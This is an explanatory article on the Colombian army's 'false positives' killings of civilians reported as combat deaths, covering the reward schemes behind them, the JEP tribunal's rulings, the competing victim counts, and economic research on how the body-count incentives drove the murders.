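# Colombia's "false positives" killings as a case of perverse metric incentives

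## What were the "false positives", and how many people were killed?

The "false positives" (*falsos positivos*) were civilians whom members of Colombia's security forces, mostly soldiers, murdered and then reported as guerrillas killed in combat. Thousands of people were killed, most of them between 2002 and 2008. The name comes from the army's use of "positive" to mean a successful result, not from the statistical term.

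Two left-wing guerrilla armies, the FARC and the smaller ELN, had been fighting the Colombian state since the 1960s. Right-wing paramilitary groups fought the guerrillas, often in league with army units, and killed many people they took for sympathisers. Peace talks with the FARC collapsed in February 2002. A few months later Álvaro Uribe, who governed until 2010, won the presidency on a promise to defeat the guerrillas by force. His Democratic Security policy enlarged the army, created new mobile brigades and kept up constant offensive operations. The fast-growing army had to show that it was winning, and its commanders came to measure success chiefly by the body count, the number of enemy dead each unit reported.

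The practice is older than Uribe's government, but it grew in scale after 2002. Recorded cases go back to 1988, according to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026).

### How a killing worked

In a typical case, a recruiter offered a job some distance from home to a man who was poor, out of work or living with a disability. The recruiter was often a civilian working with the soldiers for money. *On Their Watch* (2015), a Human Rights Watch report, draws on criminal case files and soldiers' testimony to describe how the recruiter then took the man to a remote spot, where waiting troops shot him, put a weapon on his body and reported him as an enemy combatant killed in action. A commander supplied a written order for an operation, without which the troops could not have reported combat. In several cases, according to Colombia Reports, the soldiers also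 took the victims' identity papers and dressed the bodies in camouflage, so that the army recorded the dead as unidentified guerrillas.

Some battalions did this routinely. Two former battalion officials told Human Rights Watch that they had met their commander every week for more than a year to plan such killings. They said most other units in the brigade did the same and used the same recruiters. One of the two later moved to a brigade in another region, where troops were already committing false positives, and he soon planned two more with them.

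Soldiers also killed people who had never received a job offer. In Casanare and Boyacá, they used false reports and invented criminal records to brand some people as guerrillas, killed them, and hid the bodies so their families would not find them, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP condena al coronel retirado Germán León Durán por «falsos positivos»* (2026).

By 2015, prosecutors had linked more than 180 battalions and other tactical units to alleged unlawful killings between 2002 and 2008. Human Rights Watch analysed the prosecutors' data and found that these units belonged to 41 brigades and all seven of the army's divisions, and that the killings took place in 27 of Colombia's 32 departments. Killings this widespread are unlikely to have been the work of a few rogue units.

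### Soacha, 2008

Fair Leonardo Porras Bernal was 26 and lived in Soacha, a poor city on the edge of Bogotá. Upside Down World reported that he had an intellectual disability, could not read or write, and was paralysed on the right side of his body. He disappeared on 8 January 2008, according to Amnesty International's *Colombia en busca de justicia* (2010).

The criminal court that tried his killers, the Juzgado Segundo Penal del Circuito Especializado de Cundinamarca, found that Alexander Carretero, acting for Ender Obeso, took him from Bogotá to Ocaña, a town hundreds of kilometres to the north, on the night of 9 January. A third man received him there the next day. He no longer had his phone, and his family never heard from him again. At 2.24 a.m. on 12 January the army's Mobile Brigade 15 claimed him as a combat kill in the nearby municipality of Ábrego. According to an account published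 by the European Press Prize, the soldiers had taken his papers, so he was buried in a mass grave as an unknown guerrilla.

According to an article in the Colombian publication Sur, from 2007 soldiers in this region paid civilians to bring young men from Soacha, Bogotá and other distant cities, so that nobody near the scene would recognise the bodies.

His mother, Luz Marina Bernal, searched for him for 252 days. She went to police stations, hospitals, courthouses and morgues, where officials told her that he was probably at a party or had run off with a girl. On 16 September a caller told her that his body was in a mass grave in Ocaña. The prosecutor there addressed her as the mother of a "narco-guerilla commander". She answered, "I am the mother of Fair Leonardo Porras Bernal," and told him about her son's disability. Her son had supposedly held a gun in his paralysed hand.

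The Los Angeles Times (2012) counted 22 young men from Soacha, including Porras, who turned up dead in the same distant region. Human rights groups had been reporting such killings for years, and some in the government had played them down as isolated cases. They could no longer do so credibly once the Soacha families began to speak in public. Several of the mothers formed a group, which Bernal came to lead. Within weeks of the first reports of the Soacha deaths, the government had dismissed three generals.

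In May 2012 the trial court convicted six officers and soldiers of Porras's murder and sentenced each to at least 35 years. Both the defendants and the victims' lawyer appealed, according to the appeal judgment published by the Rama Judicial, Colombia's judiciary. The Supreme Court rejected a last appeal in June 2014, which closed the case and left sentences of between 28 and 54 years (Sheldon, 2014, *6 soldiers convicted for involvement in false positives scandal*). Porras's parents, siblings and niece separately sued the Defence Ministry and the army for damages. In another trial, a judge convicted a colonel and 20 soldiers over five Soacha victims, one of them a minor.

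### The tribunal and its judgments

By 2015, Colombia's ordinary courts had convicted more than 800 army members, most of them low-ranking soldiers, for such killings. Human Rights Watch found none who had commanded a brigade or held a higher post at the time of the crimes.

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, from its Spanish initials) has gone further up the chain of command. The 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC created this tribunal to try both guerrillas and members of the security forces for crimes committed in the war. It groups killings into patterns instead of trying them one at a time. JEP's *Auto No. 033 de 2021* (2021) made public which parts of the false positives case its judges would investigate first. They would start with the regions and units that had the most victims, identify those most responsible there, and only then move to the national command.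 They reached that level in November 2026, when they named ten retired generals.

A defendant's penalty depends on whether and when he admits his part. A soldier who admits it at the outset, tells the truth and commits to repairing the harm receives a restorative penalty. He spends years on work for the victims, such as searching for the disappeared or rebuilding roads, and accepts limits on his liberty, but does not go to prison. If he admits responsibility late, the tribunal can impose an "alternative" penalty of several years in detention. A defendant who refuses to admit responsibility goes to an adversarial trial and risks up to 20 years in prison, as does one who breaks the conditions of a restorative penalty.

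The bargain offers leniency in exchange for information, and relatives have not always thought the exchange worthwhile. At a hearing in 2022, ten former members of the military admitted responsibility in front of victims' families. The most senior, General Paulino Coronado, said he had acted "by omission" and denied ordering any killings. According to a report carried by SpaceWar, Zoraida Muñoz, whose 22-year-old son Jonny Soto was killed, asked Coronado how he could speak of omission when he had given the order to his soldiers and the whole army knew what they were doing.

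The tribunal issued its first judgment on false positives in September 2025, against 12 former members of the La Popa battalion in Valledupar. Their crimes, committed between 2002 and 2005, had 135 victims, including members of the Kankuamo, Wiwa and Wayúu indigenous peoples. In July 2026 the tribunal's appeals section upheld the restorative penalties, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP confirma sanciones propias impuestas a 12 exintegrantes del Batallón ‘La Popa’* (2026). It changed the length of some and removed counts of torture and persecution that the lower section had added without following the proper procedure. The 12 men must now help to build a mausoleum with more than 700 ossuaries. The tribunal imposed its first alternative penalty in June 2026, sentencing Lieutenant Colonel Germán León Durán to five years, nine months and a day for 31 killings and disappearances, according to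 Publimetro's *JEP condenó a teniente coronel (r) a 5 años de cárcel* (2026). In October it sentenced Colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, who had commanded La Popa in 2004 and 2005, to six years and three months' detention. He had admitted late to his responsibility for 38 deaths, and must also carry out 11 duties to the victims, including handing back his medals, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026). The Dabeiba judgment followed in November, with restorative penalties of five to six years for five men over 35 victims in north-western Antioquia between 1997 and 2007. The men's statements had led searchers to 77 bodies, of which the authorities have so far returned 17 to their families, according to Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026).

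### Counting the dead

Several totals are in circulation, most from the JEP, one from the public prosecutors, and one from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre in Bogotá.

| Victims | Years covered | What the figure counts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,402 | 2002–2008 | Distinct victims in four merged databases | JEP, February 2021 |
| 7,837 | 1990–2016 | Victims in a wider set of records | JEP, April 2026 |
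| 7,961 | 1990–2016 | Victims known by name, after further additions | JEP, November 2026 |
| 2,702 | 2002–2008 | Deaths whose time, place and manner the judges have established | JEP, November 2026 |
| 2,248 | 1988–2014 | Victims in the prosecutors' report, given as a minimum | Prosecutors, 2018 |
| 1,513 | 1988–2011 | Victims in the centre's own data | CINEP |

The best-known figure is 6,402. The JEP's analysts reached it by combining two databases from the prosecutors, one from the state's National Centre for Historical Memory and one from a coalition of human rights organisations. The same person could appear several times, so they merged duplicate records, first within each database and then across all four. The total was about three times the JEP's initial figure. The judges called it provisional because they were still receiving testimony and adding data from the military courts.

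In the merged records, the yearly number of victims rose from 74 in 2001 to 473 in 2002, peaked at 1,624 in 2007, and then fell to 792 in 2008 and 122 in 2009. The timing of the killings is better established than the total, because the prosecutors, the memory centre and the human rights coalition had each independently found 2007 to be the worst year, though they disagree about how many people died.

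The JEP announced the figure of 7,837 in April 2026. Its president, Alejandro Ramelli, said that the period under examination had grown from 2002–2008 to 1990–2016, and that officers were also confessing to killings nobody had investigated (Dorado Suaza, *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*, 2026). By November the tribunal had added 124 victims (El Espectador, *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, 2026).

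The newer totals cover 27 years and the 6,402 figure covers only seven, so they are not directly comparable. Most of the apparent rise probably comes from the longer period. According to the 2021 order, 78% of the victims in its merged records, which covered 1978 to 2016, were killed between 2000 and 2008. This implies that the tribunal already had more than 8,000 victims on file for the whole span. The difference in periods matters in Colombian politics. Gustavo Petro, then the president, responded to the April figure by blaming all 7,837 deaths on Democratic Security, although the count begins twelve years before Uribe took office and ends six years after he left.

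The figure of 2,702 covers the same seven years as 6,402 but includes only deaths for which the judges have established when, where and how the victim died. According to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026), these deaths occurred in 1,625 events, which 44 other people survived. They too peak in 2007, with 856 deaths. The tribunal chose to begin with the worst-affected regions and units and has not examined every death on the longer list, so the lower figure does not mean that the judges have rejected the remaining cases.

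CINEP's total is the lowest, although it spans 24 years. The centre documents cases on its own, whereas the JEP could combine the state's criminal files with the work of human rights organisations. Economists have still used CINEP's data to study the causes of the killings. The data are better suited to comparing places and periods than to estimating the death toll.

The case is often cited as a warning about metrics because the army rewarded its soldiers for the number of enemies they reported dead, and soldiers across the country raised that number by murdering civilians.

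## How were kills rewarded, and how did murdered civilians pass as combat deaths?

Commanders were rewarding kills with leave, money and promotion soon after Uribe took office in August 2002. The best-known written rules added money to this system three years later, when soldiers were already murdering civilians in large numbers.

### The written rewards

In 2004 General Martín Orlando Carreño, then head of the army, issued a circular that set a minimum number of kills and captures for commanders who wanted the distinguished service medal. It gave special credit for operations that killed at least five "narcoterrorists", according to a JEP (2025) communiqué announcing charges against 28 retired soldiers over killings on the Caribbean coast.

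On 17 November 2005 the Defence Ministry followed with Directive 29, a secret schedule of payments that later leaked to the press. It offered money for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups, for seized weapons and for information. The sums for people ran from four million pesos, then roughly US$2,000, to five billion pesos for the most senior leaders. Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, an economic study of the killings, identify four weak points in the directive:

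- The ministry intended the rewards for outside informants, but the text did not exclude soldiers, and some of them collected.
- It allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders and set no limit at all for low-ranking guerrillas. An unknown man in camouflage could easily pass for one of these.
- No superior had to approve an operation in advance for it to earn a reward.
- Intelligence produced after a killing could serve to justify it.

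A unit could therefore kill someone first and find an informant later. The directive also authorized payments for captures, but a captured civilian could tell a judge who he was.

In practice, soldiers who killed civilians received money meant for informants. Human Rights Watch found that after a false positive, commanders would sign off on an official payment to a supposed informant, who was either invented or a real person who knew nothing about it, and the troops kept some or all of the cash. Colombia Support Network's *The Hidden Links That Enabled “False Positives”* (2025) reports that Major Julio César Parga, who commanded the Gaula Córdoba, an army unit set up to fight kidnapping and extortion, confessed to buying false intelligence reports to justify missions and recording the cost as rewards to informants. The JEP calculated that under his command the unit spent at least 91 million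 pesos of its secret intelligence funds on weapons, recruiters and other costs of the killings.

Decree 1400 of 5 May 2006 offered larger sums to far fewer people. Soldiers and members of the DAS, then Colombia's intelligence agency, could receive up to 12 times their monthly salary for successful operations of "national importance". Only very high-ranking people qualified, and the president approved the bonuses. Acemoglu and colleagues say the bonuses did not directly cause false positives, but see the decree as another sign of the government's general approach. Uribe revoked it in May 2007.

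### Leave, medals and rankings

Ordinary soldiers were usually rewarded with leave. A soldier from the Bajes Battalion told prosecutors that in 2004 his colonel gave five days off for each death and that everyone knew it. A former officer in another battalion said his men got 35 days off after several false positives in 2005, and that nobody objected because each case brought them leave. A 2010 report by Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, includes another soldier's account that men tried to "earn" leave as important holidays approached. In April 2007, soldiers of the Rifles Battalion killed the brother of a fellow soldier. The victim's brother told investigators that Mother's Day was close and the unit had no results that would earn it leave.

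Soldiers received other rewards for kills too. A lieutenant who confessed to false positives said the killings had made him a candidate for a medal and won him a place on a special forces course. Another soldier testified that the army sent a sergeant to the United States for a human rights course, and that the sergeant went back to the killings when he returned. Members of the Gaula Córdoba received special lunches, bicycles, clothes, shoes and household appliances.

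Officers who reported no kills risked losing their posts. Robinson González del Río, a retired lieutenant colonel who has admitted to at least 27 false positives, told prosecutors that General Mario Montoya, head of the army from 2006 to 2008, named the country's ten best units every Monday. A battalion with 40 demobilised guerrillas and one kill would rank below one with one demobilised guerrilla and four kills, even though it had taken many more fighters out of the war. When units reported arrests over the radio, Montoya allegedly replied that only combat kills counted. Montoya has told prosecutors that he tried to prevent his troops from killing civilians, according to Human Rights Watch (2018).

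From 2005, the service records of battalion-level commanders in the 10th Armoured Brigade contained commitments to a minimum number of kills. The brigade later demanded 20% more than the previous year's result, and after that 10% more, regardless of a unit's size or purpose. The brigade's commanders from that time gave the JEP no explanation for these figures. A target based on the previous year's result also punishes honesty, because a unit that inflates its count one year has to beat the inflated figure the next.

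The pressure extended to units with little reason to be in combat. The Santa Bárbara Battalion, created in June 2005, was supposed to provide artillery support and air defence in La Guajira. Late that year the head of the Joint Caribbean Command visited and threatened to remove anyone who did not produce results, above all kills. The battalion went on to report 28 kills by August 2008, more than half of them murders. In Antioquia, the Pedro Nel Ospina Battalion specialised in building bridges and other public works, yet it reported 86 combat kills in 2006.

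Every kill reported in 2006 by Fured 1, a special unit of the Joint Caribbean Command, was illegal. The army gave officers who had been "successful" there command of young or newly created units so that those units would also report more kills. The JEP names these transfers and competition between units among the reasons the practice spread along the coast.

### Why colonels felt it most

Promotion to general was the most competitive step in an army career. Colonels led battalions and generals commanded most regular brigades, and there were almost ten times as many battalions as regular brigades. Earlier promotions were much less competitive, because a battalion had only about four companies and a company about four platoons. A candidate for general also needed 28 years of service, the required promotion courses, at least two postgraduate degrees and the approval of Congress.

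Uribe expanded the armed forces from about 160,000 to 430,000 troops by the end of the decade, which created new brigades faster than the army could produce generals. The army therefore gave brigades to colonels, who were still competing for promotion to general, the hardest promotion of their careers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this made colonels especially responsive to the rewards for kills. Generals commanding brigades could also hope to rise further, but they had already won that promotion.

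Testimony from inside the army fits this account. Captain Antonio Rozo Valbuena, formerly of the Gaula Córdoba, asked judges to investigate a general who, he said, had committed scores of false positives as a colonel to gather enough "statistics" for promotion. In Casanare, a soldier alleged that Henry Torres Escalante, then the colonel commanding the 16th Brigade, told subordinates to talk to him about killings, not captures. Such witnesses often had reasons to blame their superiors, so their statements are better evidence of how subordinates understood the incentives than of what any one colonel intended.

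### How a murder became a combat death

The unit that did the killing also supplied most of the evidence about it. Its operations staff wrote the orders or altered them afterwards, its soldiers described the supposed fight, and its commander then reported the result to the brigade. The economist Canice Prendergast has warned against offering performance pay to anyone who both diagnoses a problem and cures it. Colombian units had both roles, because they identified the enemy as well as killing him, and they also certified that the dead had been enemies.

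In 2007, soldiers of the Sucre Joint Task Force took Arles de Jesús Álvarez Pastrana to the site of a supposed clash with a criminal gang and killed him there, according to a ruling published by the Rama Judicial. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Luis Fernando Borja, knew about it. On 17 September he signed a false radio message to his superiors in the 11th Brigade that made the operation look legal.

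The soldiers also had to deceive, or win over, the civilian investigators who were supposed to inspect the scene. In the Gaula Córdoba, the men took turns killing to avoid suspicion and made sure fingerprints and powder marks would support their story. Rozo said an investigator from the prosecutors' technical unit would then refuse to carry out the legally required removal of the body, citing security concerns and claiming to be off duty.

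Much of the staging was careless. Photographs published by the magazine *Semana* in 2010 showed victims with their fingers on the triggers of guns that tests proved had not been fired. One man wore his boots on the wrong feet, and another had an ammunition magazine inside his boot, where it would have hurt him when he walked. Soldiers had put grenades in a victim's pockets, which would be an absurd place to carry them in a firefight. In one case in an internal military inquiry, troops reported using 16 grenades and 200 rounds of ammunition but recovered only one revolver.

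Some of the warning signs were visible in the army's own statistics. In Colombia the police deal with ordinary crime, and soldiers may shoot a common criminal only in exceptional circumstances, such as to protect life. Yet the number of common criminals the army reported killing rose from 27 in 2004 to 325 in 2007, when it exceeded the number of ELN guerrillas reported killed. From 2009 to 2014 the average was about five a year.

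Commanders also had more direct warnings. The JEP found that from at least the first half of 2006, three brigade headquarters in the Caribbean region received complaints showing the scale of the killings from bodies including the Red Cross and the UN human rights office. They dismissed the complaints as "legal warfare", an attempt to fight the army through the courts. Human Rights Watch found that military judges generally failed to take basic investigative steps, and that some told soldiers how to arrange a scene to look like combat. In a passage that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, Alston reported in 2010 that estimates of impunity for alleged killings by the security forces ran as high as 98.5%. Although that figure covers all the security forces, not only the army, soldiers had good reason to think they would go unpunished.

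With rewards this large and checks this weak, the army's leaders could no longer learn much about the war from the body count. The JEP's judges reviewed 796 deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat kills between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, about 76%, were unlawful killings.

### The 11th Brigade under two commanders

Colonel William Hernán Peña Forero led the 11th Brigade, based in Córdoba, in 2006 and 2007. Borja, who ran the brigade's task force in Sucre from 2007, said in his confession that Peña worried about how the brigade ranked in kills and wanted it to come first. According to Borja, Peña set targets and told subordinates how to claim rewards for false positives, and officers who missed their quota had to leave.

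Borja admitted to 57 false positives, although *Ex-Colombian army colonel confesses to 50 extrajudicial killings* (Daugherty, 2012) gives the number as 50. He said that a major explained the method to him when he took over, and that some of the soldiers already had the job of finding victims and weapons. His account agrees with the JEP's finding that more than 55% of the task force's reported kills in 2006, and all of them in 2007, were irregular. The tribunal charged Peña in April 2025.

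General Jorge Arturo Salgado then replaced Peña, evidently in November 2007. The economic study gives the year as 2017, but Human Rights Watch places his command in 2007 and 2008. Salgado investigated the unusually high number of reported kills, confirmed irregularities and dismissed Borja. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year.

The alleged unlawful killings that prosecutors attributed to the brigade fell even faster, by about 90%, from 125 in 2007 to 13 in 2008. Nationally, the number attributed to state agents fell by roughly half over the same period, from more than 1,100 to more than 550. The national decline can therefore explain only part of the brigade's, and a commander who questioned the numbers probably made a real difference while the army's rewards were still largely in place.

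An officer who had commanded troops under the 11th Brigade told prosecutors that all its units committed false positives in 2007 and 2008. He said one brigade commander had asked him for kills at a day's notice to fill the monthly quota, and that a new commander later asked him for three a month. Human Rights Watch agreed not to publish the names of the witness or the officers he accused, so readers cannot link his statement to any particular commander. His account suggests that demands for kills continued after at least one change of command.

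### The case against the generals

On 19 November 2026 the JEP named ten retired generals as bearing the greatest responsibility for the spread of the killings across the country between 2005 and 2008. They had held posts in division commands, the Joint Caribbean Command, the army's inspectorate and the army command.

According to the judges, the killings at first had several causes, including soldiers' habit of treating certain civilians as guerrilla supporters, collusion with paramilitaries and pressure for results. Between 2005 and 2008, they said, a de facto policy made combat kills the main indicator of operational success, and the practice spread nationwide. Yet in 2006 and 2007, as the JEP had already found on the Caribbean coast, the Defence Ministry and the armed forces command were taking steps to favour captures while brigade commanders kept demanding kills.

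The tribunal holds Montoya responsible for consolidating this policy and making it institutional. Europa Press reports that the tribunal also accuses him of creating ways to cover up the crimes and of adopting measures that only "appeared to respond to the irregularities". If so, some of the apparent safeguards of those years helped the killings continue.

Montoya, Óscar González Peña and Luis Roberto Pico had repeatedly said they would not accept responsibility, so the judges sent their cases to the JEP's prosecution unit for adversarial proceedings. Press reports differ on whether the other seven accepted responsibility. Telenord's *Identifican a 10 generales como máximos responsables de ejecución de civiles* says they did, but according to Radio Santa Fe's more detailed account, the tribunal had only called on them to do so.

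The tribunal has established 2,077 deaths for 2005 to 2008, the years covered by the decision against the ten generals. The figure of 2,702 in headlines about the generals includes deaths from 2002 onward.

A few months earlier, at a hearing in Valledupar in July 2026, retired Major General Jorge Enrique Navarrete admitted that the pressure and incentives he imposed on his subordinates had contributed to 28 killings while he commanded the Juan José Rondón cavalry group, according to El País' *General (r) admite ante la JEP responsabilidad por 28 falsos positivos* (2026). He said that he had pressed for results in the form of combat deaths and that this had distorted the institution's duty. Confessing gave him the prospect of a lighter penalty, but he was describing pressure he had applied himself, whereas most of the earlier testimony came from men who had been under such pressure.

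Colonel Publio Hernán Mejía, who commanded the La Popa Battalion, denied responsibility and received 20 years in prison. According to Colombia Reports' *Colombia’s war crimes tribunal sentences former “Americas’ Best Soldier”*, his former soldiers helped establish that he had created a system that punished them for arresting suspected guerrillas and rewarded them for killing.

### What changed after 2008

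The first serious attempt at reform came in November 2007, before the Soacha scandal, when a new directive gave demobilisations and arrests priority over combat kills. It was not enough, since prosecutors were investigating more than 550 alleged unlawful killings from 2008.

The dismissals of October 2008 had more effect. The government removed 27 officers and soldiers, 11 of them from the 14th Brigade, including its commander. Montoya resigned in November. The government set up a specialised unit in the Attorney General's Office to investigate the killings, and the ministry issued directives in 2008 and 2009 that amended Directive 29.

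Human Rights Watch, citing the Attorney General's Office, put the reported false positives at fewer than a dozen a year from 2009. The JEP's merged records list far more, 122 victims in 2009, but also show a steep fall. The army's total of reported combat kills, real and false together, dropped from 2,983 in 2007 to 553 in 2009. The dismissals, the scrutiny and the new rules arrived almost together, so it is hard to say which did most to stop the killings.

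The army returned to numerical targets in 2019. That May, the New York Times reported that General Nicacio Martínez, then head of the army, had ordered commanders to double the number of guerrillas and criminals they killed, captured or induced to surrender, and that officers had to sign written pledges. The orders included an instruction not to "demand perfection" before launching an attack. Although the target counted captures and surrenders as well as kills, officers told the newspaper they feared a return of the false positives. President Iván Duque appointed a commission to review the army's orders, and the army withdrew the instruction to double results.

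## How much of the killing can be put down to the rewards?

Nobody has a reliable percentage. The best statistical evidence comes from an economic study by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that the killings rose more where commanders had the most to gain from a high body count and where the courts were least likely to expose a murder. This is good evidence that the rewards made the killing worse, but it does not show how many of the victims would have lived if the army had never rewarded kills.

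### The officer's choice

The study's model extends one that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, about workers who divide their effort among several tasks. Here an army officer divides his effort between fighting and murder. Fighting produces true positives, meaning real members of an armed group killed by government forces. Murdering civilians produces false positives. If a_T is the effort he puts into fighting and a_F the effort he puts into murder, his superiors see only his measured performance, which apart from luck is

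a_T + α·a_F

where α is the share of a false positive that passes for a combat kill. It runs from 0, if investigators expose every murder, to 1, if they expose none.

The officer earns πs for each unit of measured performance, where s is the strength of the army's rewards and π is how much he personally cares about them. A colonel hoping to become a general cares a great deal. Effort put into either fighting or murder is a burden to him, and each further unit is a greater burden than the last. The last parameter, δ, is how much one kind of effort crowds out the other. When δ is above zero, putting more effort into murder makes fighting more burdensome.

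Suppose that no civilians die by accident, both cost parameters are 1, πs = 1 and δ = 0.5. The officer then chooses the a_T and a_F that maximise

a_T + α·a_F − ½a_T² − ½a_F² − 0.5·a_T·a_F

For any α of 0.5 or more, the solution is a_T = (1 − 0.5α)/0.75 and a_F = (α − 0.5)/0.75.

| Share that passes (α) | Effort on fighting (a_T) | Effort on murder (a_F) | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
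| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When α goes from 0.5 to 0.8, measured performance rises by 12% while effort on fighting falls by a fifth, so headquarters would think the unit was improving. The officer also gains, because his reward minus the cost of his effort rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The authors therefore expected powerful officers to try to weaken the local courts, unless they were very averse to risk. In this example the officer gives up murder altogether once α falls to 0.5, because he then does better by putting all his effort into fighting, so investigators do not have to catch everyone.

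Doubling s doubles both efforts. With α at 0.8, a_T rises to 1.6 and a_F to 0.8. The number of dead grows even faster, because in the model it rises exponentially with effort. Stronger rewards therefore increase both fighting and murder in the model, and the quality of the checks determines the mix of the two.

Cárdenas and Villa (2013), in *La política de seguridad democrática y las ejecuciones extrajudiciales*, modelled the killings as a problem of bonuses, audits and penalties. In their model, a unit commits no false positives until the payment per reported kill passes a threshold. That threshold rises with the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. They argue that Uribe's government raised the payment but left audits and penalties unchanged.

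### What the data show

Acemoglu and colleagues tested their model on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, treating 2003 to 2008 as the years of the rewards. They took their data on false positives from CINEP. They measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned judicial staff between 1995 and 1999, before the rewards could have affected it. They could not obtain the army's historical command records, so they worked out who had led each brigade from archived copies of the army's website and old newspaper reports.

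False positive incidents averaged 0.010 per municipality per year before 2003, 0.132 in 2003–2008 and 0.007 afterwards. Incidents in which the security forces killed real fighters rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, and the number of fighters killed in them fell. The paper attributes this partly to the guerrillas' retreat to remoter areas. Defence Ministry figures show guerrilla deaths rising instead, but the researchers had good reason to distrust them. With captures and demobilisations included, the official figures for 2002–2007 imply that the guerrillas lost more than 50,000 members, when their estimated strength was about 15,000.

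Much else changed in Colombia after 2002, so the authors compared each municipality with its own past rather than relying on these national averages. They removed the changes common to the whole country in each year and allowed for differences in population, poverty, coca growing, earlier attacks and many other factors. The table gives their main estimates for 2003–2008, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means incidents rose more where the courts were weaker, or where colonels led more of the brigades.

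| | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|
| Weak courts | 0.159 (0.039) | −0.061 (0.088) |
| Colonels in command | 0.032 (0.016) | 0.043 (0.024) |

The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of incidents. The figure of 0.159 compares a municipality where every complaint concerned judicial staff with one where none did. The share of complaints concerning judicial staff averaged about 7%, so the real differences between municipalities were much smaller than 0.159 might suggest. That estimate is still four times its standard error, while the estimate for colonels is only twice its own.

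The evidence counts against the possibility that the civilians died by accident in a harder-fought war and that soldiers then covered up their mistakes. If that had happened, weak courts should have brought more true positives as well, because an officer who can pass off accidental victims as guerrillas gets more credit for every operation and so has more reason to fight. But the estimated effect of weak courts on true positives is slightly negative and well within its margin of error. Adding the number of true positives in each municipality as a control also hardly changed the results for false positives.

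The extra killing under colonels probably wasn't mainly due to their having less experience than generals or being worse at keeping discipline. The places they commanded showed no unusual rise in false positives in 2002, before the rewards, and the extra killing there had disappeared by 2009. If inexperience had been the main problem, the killings should have continued after the reward years, when colonels led an average of 44% of brigades, compared with 22% during them.

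During the reward years, the share of complaints that concerned judicial staff rose by about 1.5 percentage points more where colonels led all the brigades than where they led none. This fits the prediction that officers would try to weaken the courts, but the evidence is shaky. The same places already differed from the rest in 2002, and that earlier difference disappears only when the most extreme observations are dropped.

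Places with more colonels did not become safer either. Guerrilla and paramilitary attacks there did not fall relative to other places, and the government's own attacks became slightly less common. The paper's admittedly speculative explanation is that the murders destroyed people's trust in the army. This comparison between places cannot show whether Uribe's campaign weakened the guerrillas nationally, because it leaves out any gain shared by the whole country.

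### Why the study cannot give a total

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 6–7% fewer false positives if generals had led every brigade, and about 10% fewer if every municipality had had courts as good as the best. True positives would have fallen by about 2% in the first case and risen by roughly 1–2% in the second, so better checks would have done little harm to the army's war effort.

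Both calculations leave the rewards in place and change only who commanded or how well the courts worked, so these figures are not the share of the killing that the rewards caused. If the rewards increased killings in every municipality at once, the adjustment for each year absorbs that effect, and no estimate in the study includes it. The authors think this common effect may have been much larger than the differences they measured.

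The national trend gives a rough upper limit on the rewards' effect. If incidents had continued at their 2000–2002 rate, there would have been about 92% fewer of them in 2003–2008. But 2000–2002 was unusually quiet for this crime. In the CINEP figures that Cárdenas and Villa published, there would have been about 82% fewer victims in 2003–2008 if the number had stayed at its 1990–2001 average. Both estimates include the effects of everything else that changed, such as the collapse of the peace talks and the expansion of the army. The army's growth cannot explain most of the rise, since troop numbers did not quite triple while incidents rose thirteenfold. But nobody can say how much of the remainder the rewards caused.

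The end of the killings is no easier to interpret, because s and α in the model fell together. According to JusticeInfo's *Colombia: the 'false positive' number that sets off a political storm* (2021), the government changed the incentives between 2007 and 2009, but it also gave commanders legal advisers, brought in civilian investigators to treat combat zones as crime scenes, and moved hundreds of cases out of the military courts.

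The paper says that its estimates do not correspond to causal effects. The result for weak courts holds up much better in robustness checks than the result for colonels. The colonel result is smaller and usually no longer statistically significant without the control variables, and it weakens when each municipality has its own trend. Only 13 of the 158 officers in the data commanded a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few to test whether the same man behaved differently after promotion. Colonels led fewer than 1% of brigades in 2003 and 2004, while CINEP's count of victims rose from 39 in 2002 to 122 in 2004, so the ambitions of colonels in charge of brigades cannot explain the first part of the increase.

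The study's CINEP data cover 1,181 deaths over 11 years, less than a fifth of the 6,402 that the JEP counted for seven of those years. If CINEP missed a similar share of deaths everywhere, the comparisons between places are still sound. If it missed a larger share where the courts were weak, the study understates how much the courts mattered, and if it missed a smaller share there, the study overstates it.

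Some of the early rise in killings may have had nothing to do with the Uribe government's incentives. CINEP's yearly count rose from 9 victims in 2001 to 39 in 2002, but Uribe took office only in August 2002, and the study treats that year as before the rewards.

### Other explanations

Soldiers were murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas long before Uribe took office in 2002. The figures in Cárdenas and Villa include 414 victims between 1990 and 2001, about a quarter of all those recorded up to 2009, and 111 of them died in 1993. Rewards that began under Uribe cannot have caused these deaths. Older rewards may have played a part, but neither economic study measured any.

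Hatred is another possible motive. Soldiers who regarded certain civilians as guerrilla supporters did not need a bonus to kill them. They also had good reason to report the killings as combat deaths even if they earned no leave for it, because those were the only killings for which nobody would prosecute them. The staging of the bodies is therefore weak evidence that soldiers killed for rewards.

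The choice of victims is better evidence. JusticeInfo reported that soldiers in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border, deliberately picked people with mental illnesses or drug problems and lured others from distant parts of the country. Soldiers could hardly have mistaken a stranger from Bogotá for a local guerrilla sympathiser. Sur reports that when the JEP charged 11 people over 120 murders committed there in 2007 and 2008, it said the purpose of the murders was to increase the official statistics of military success.

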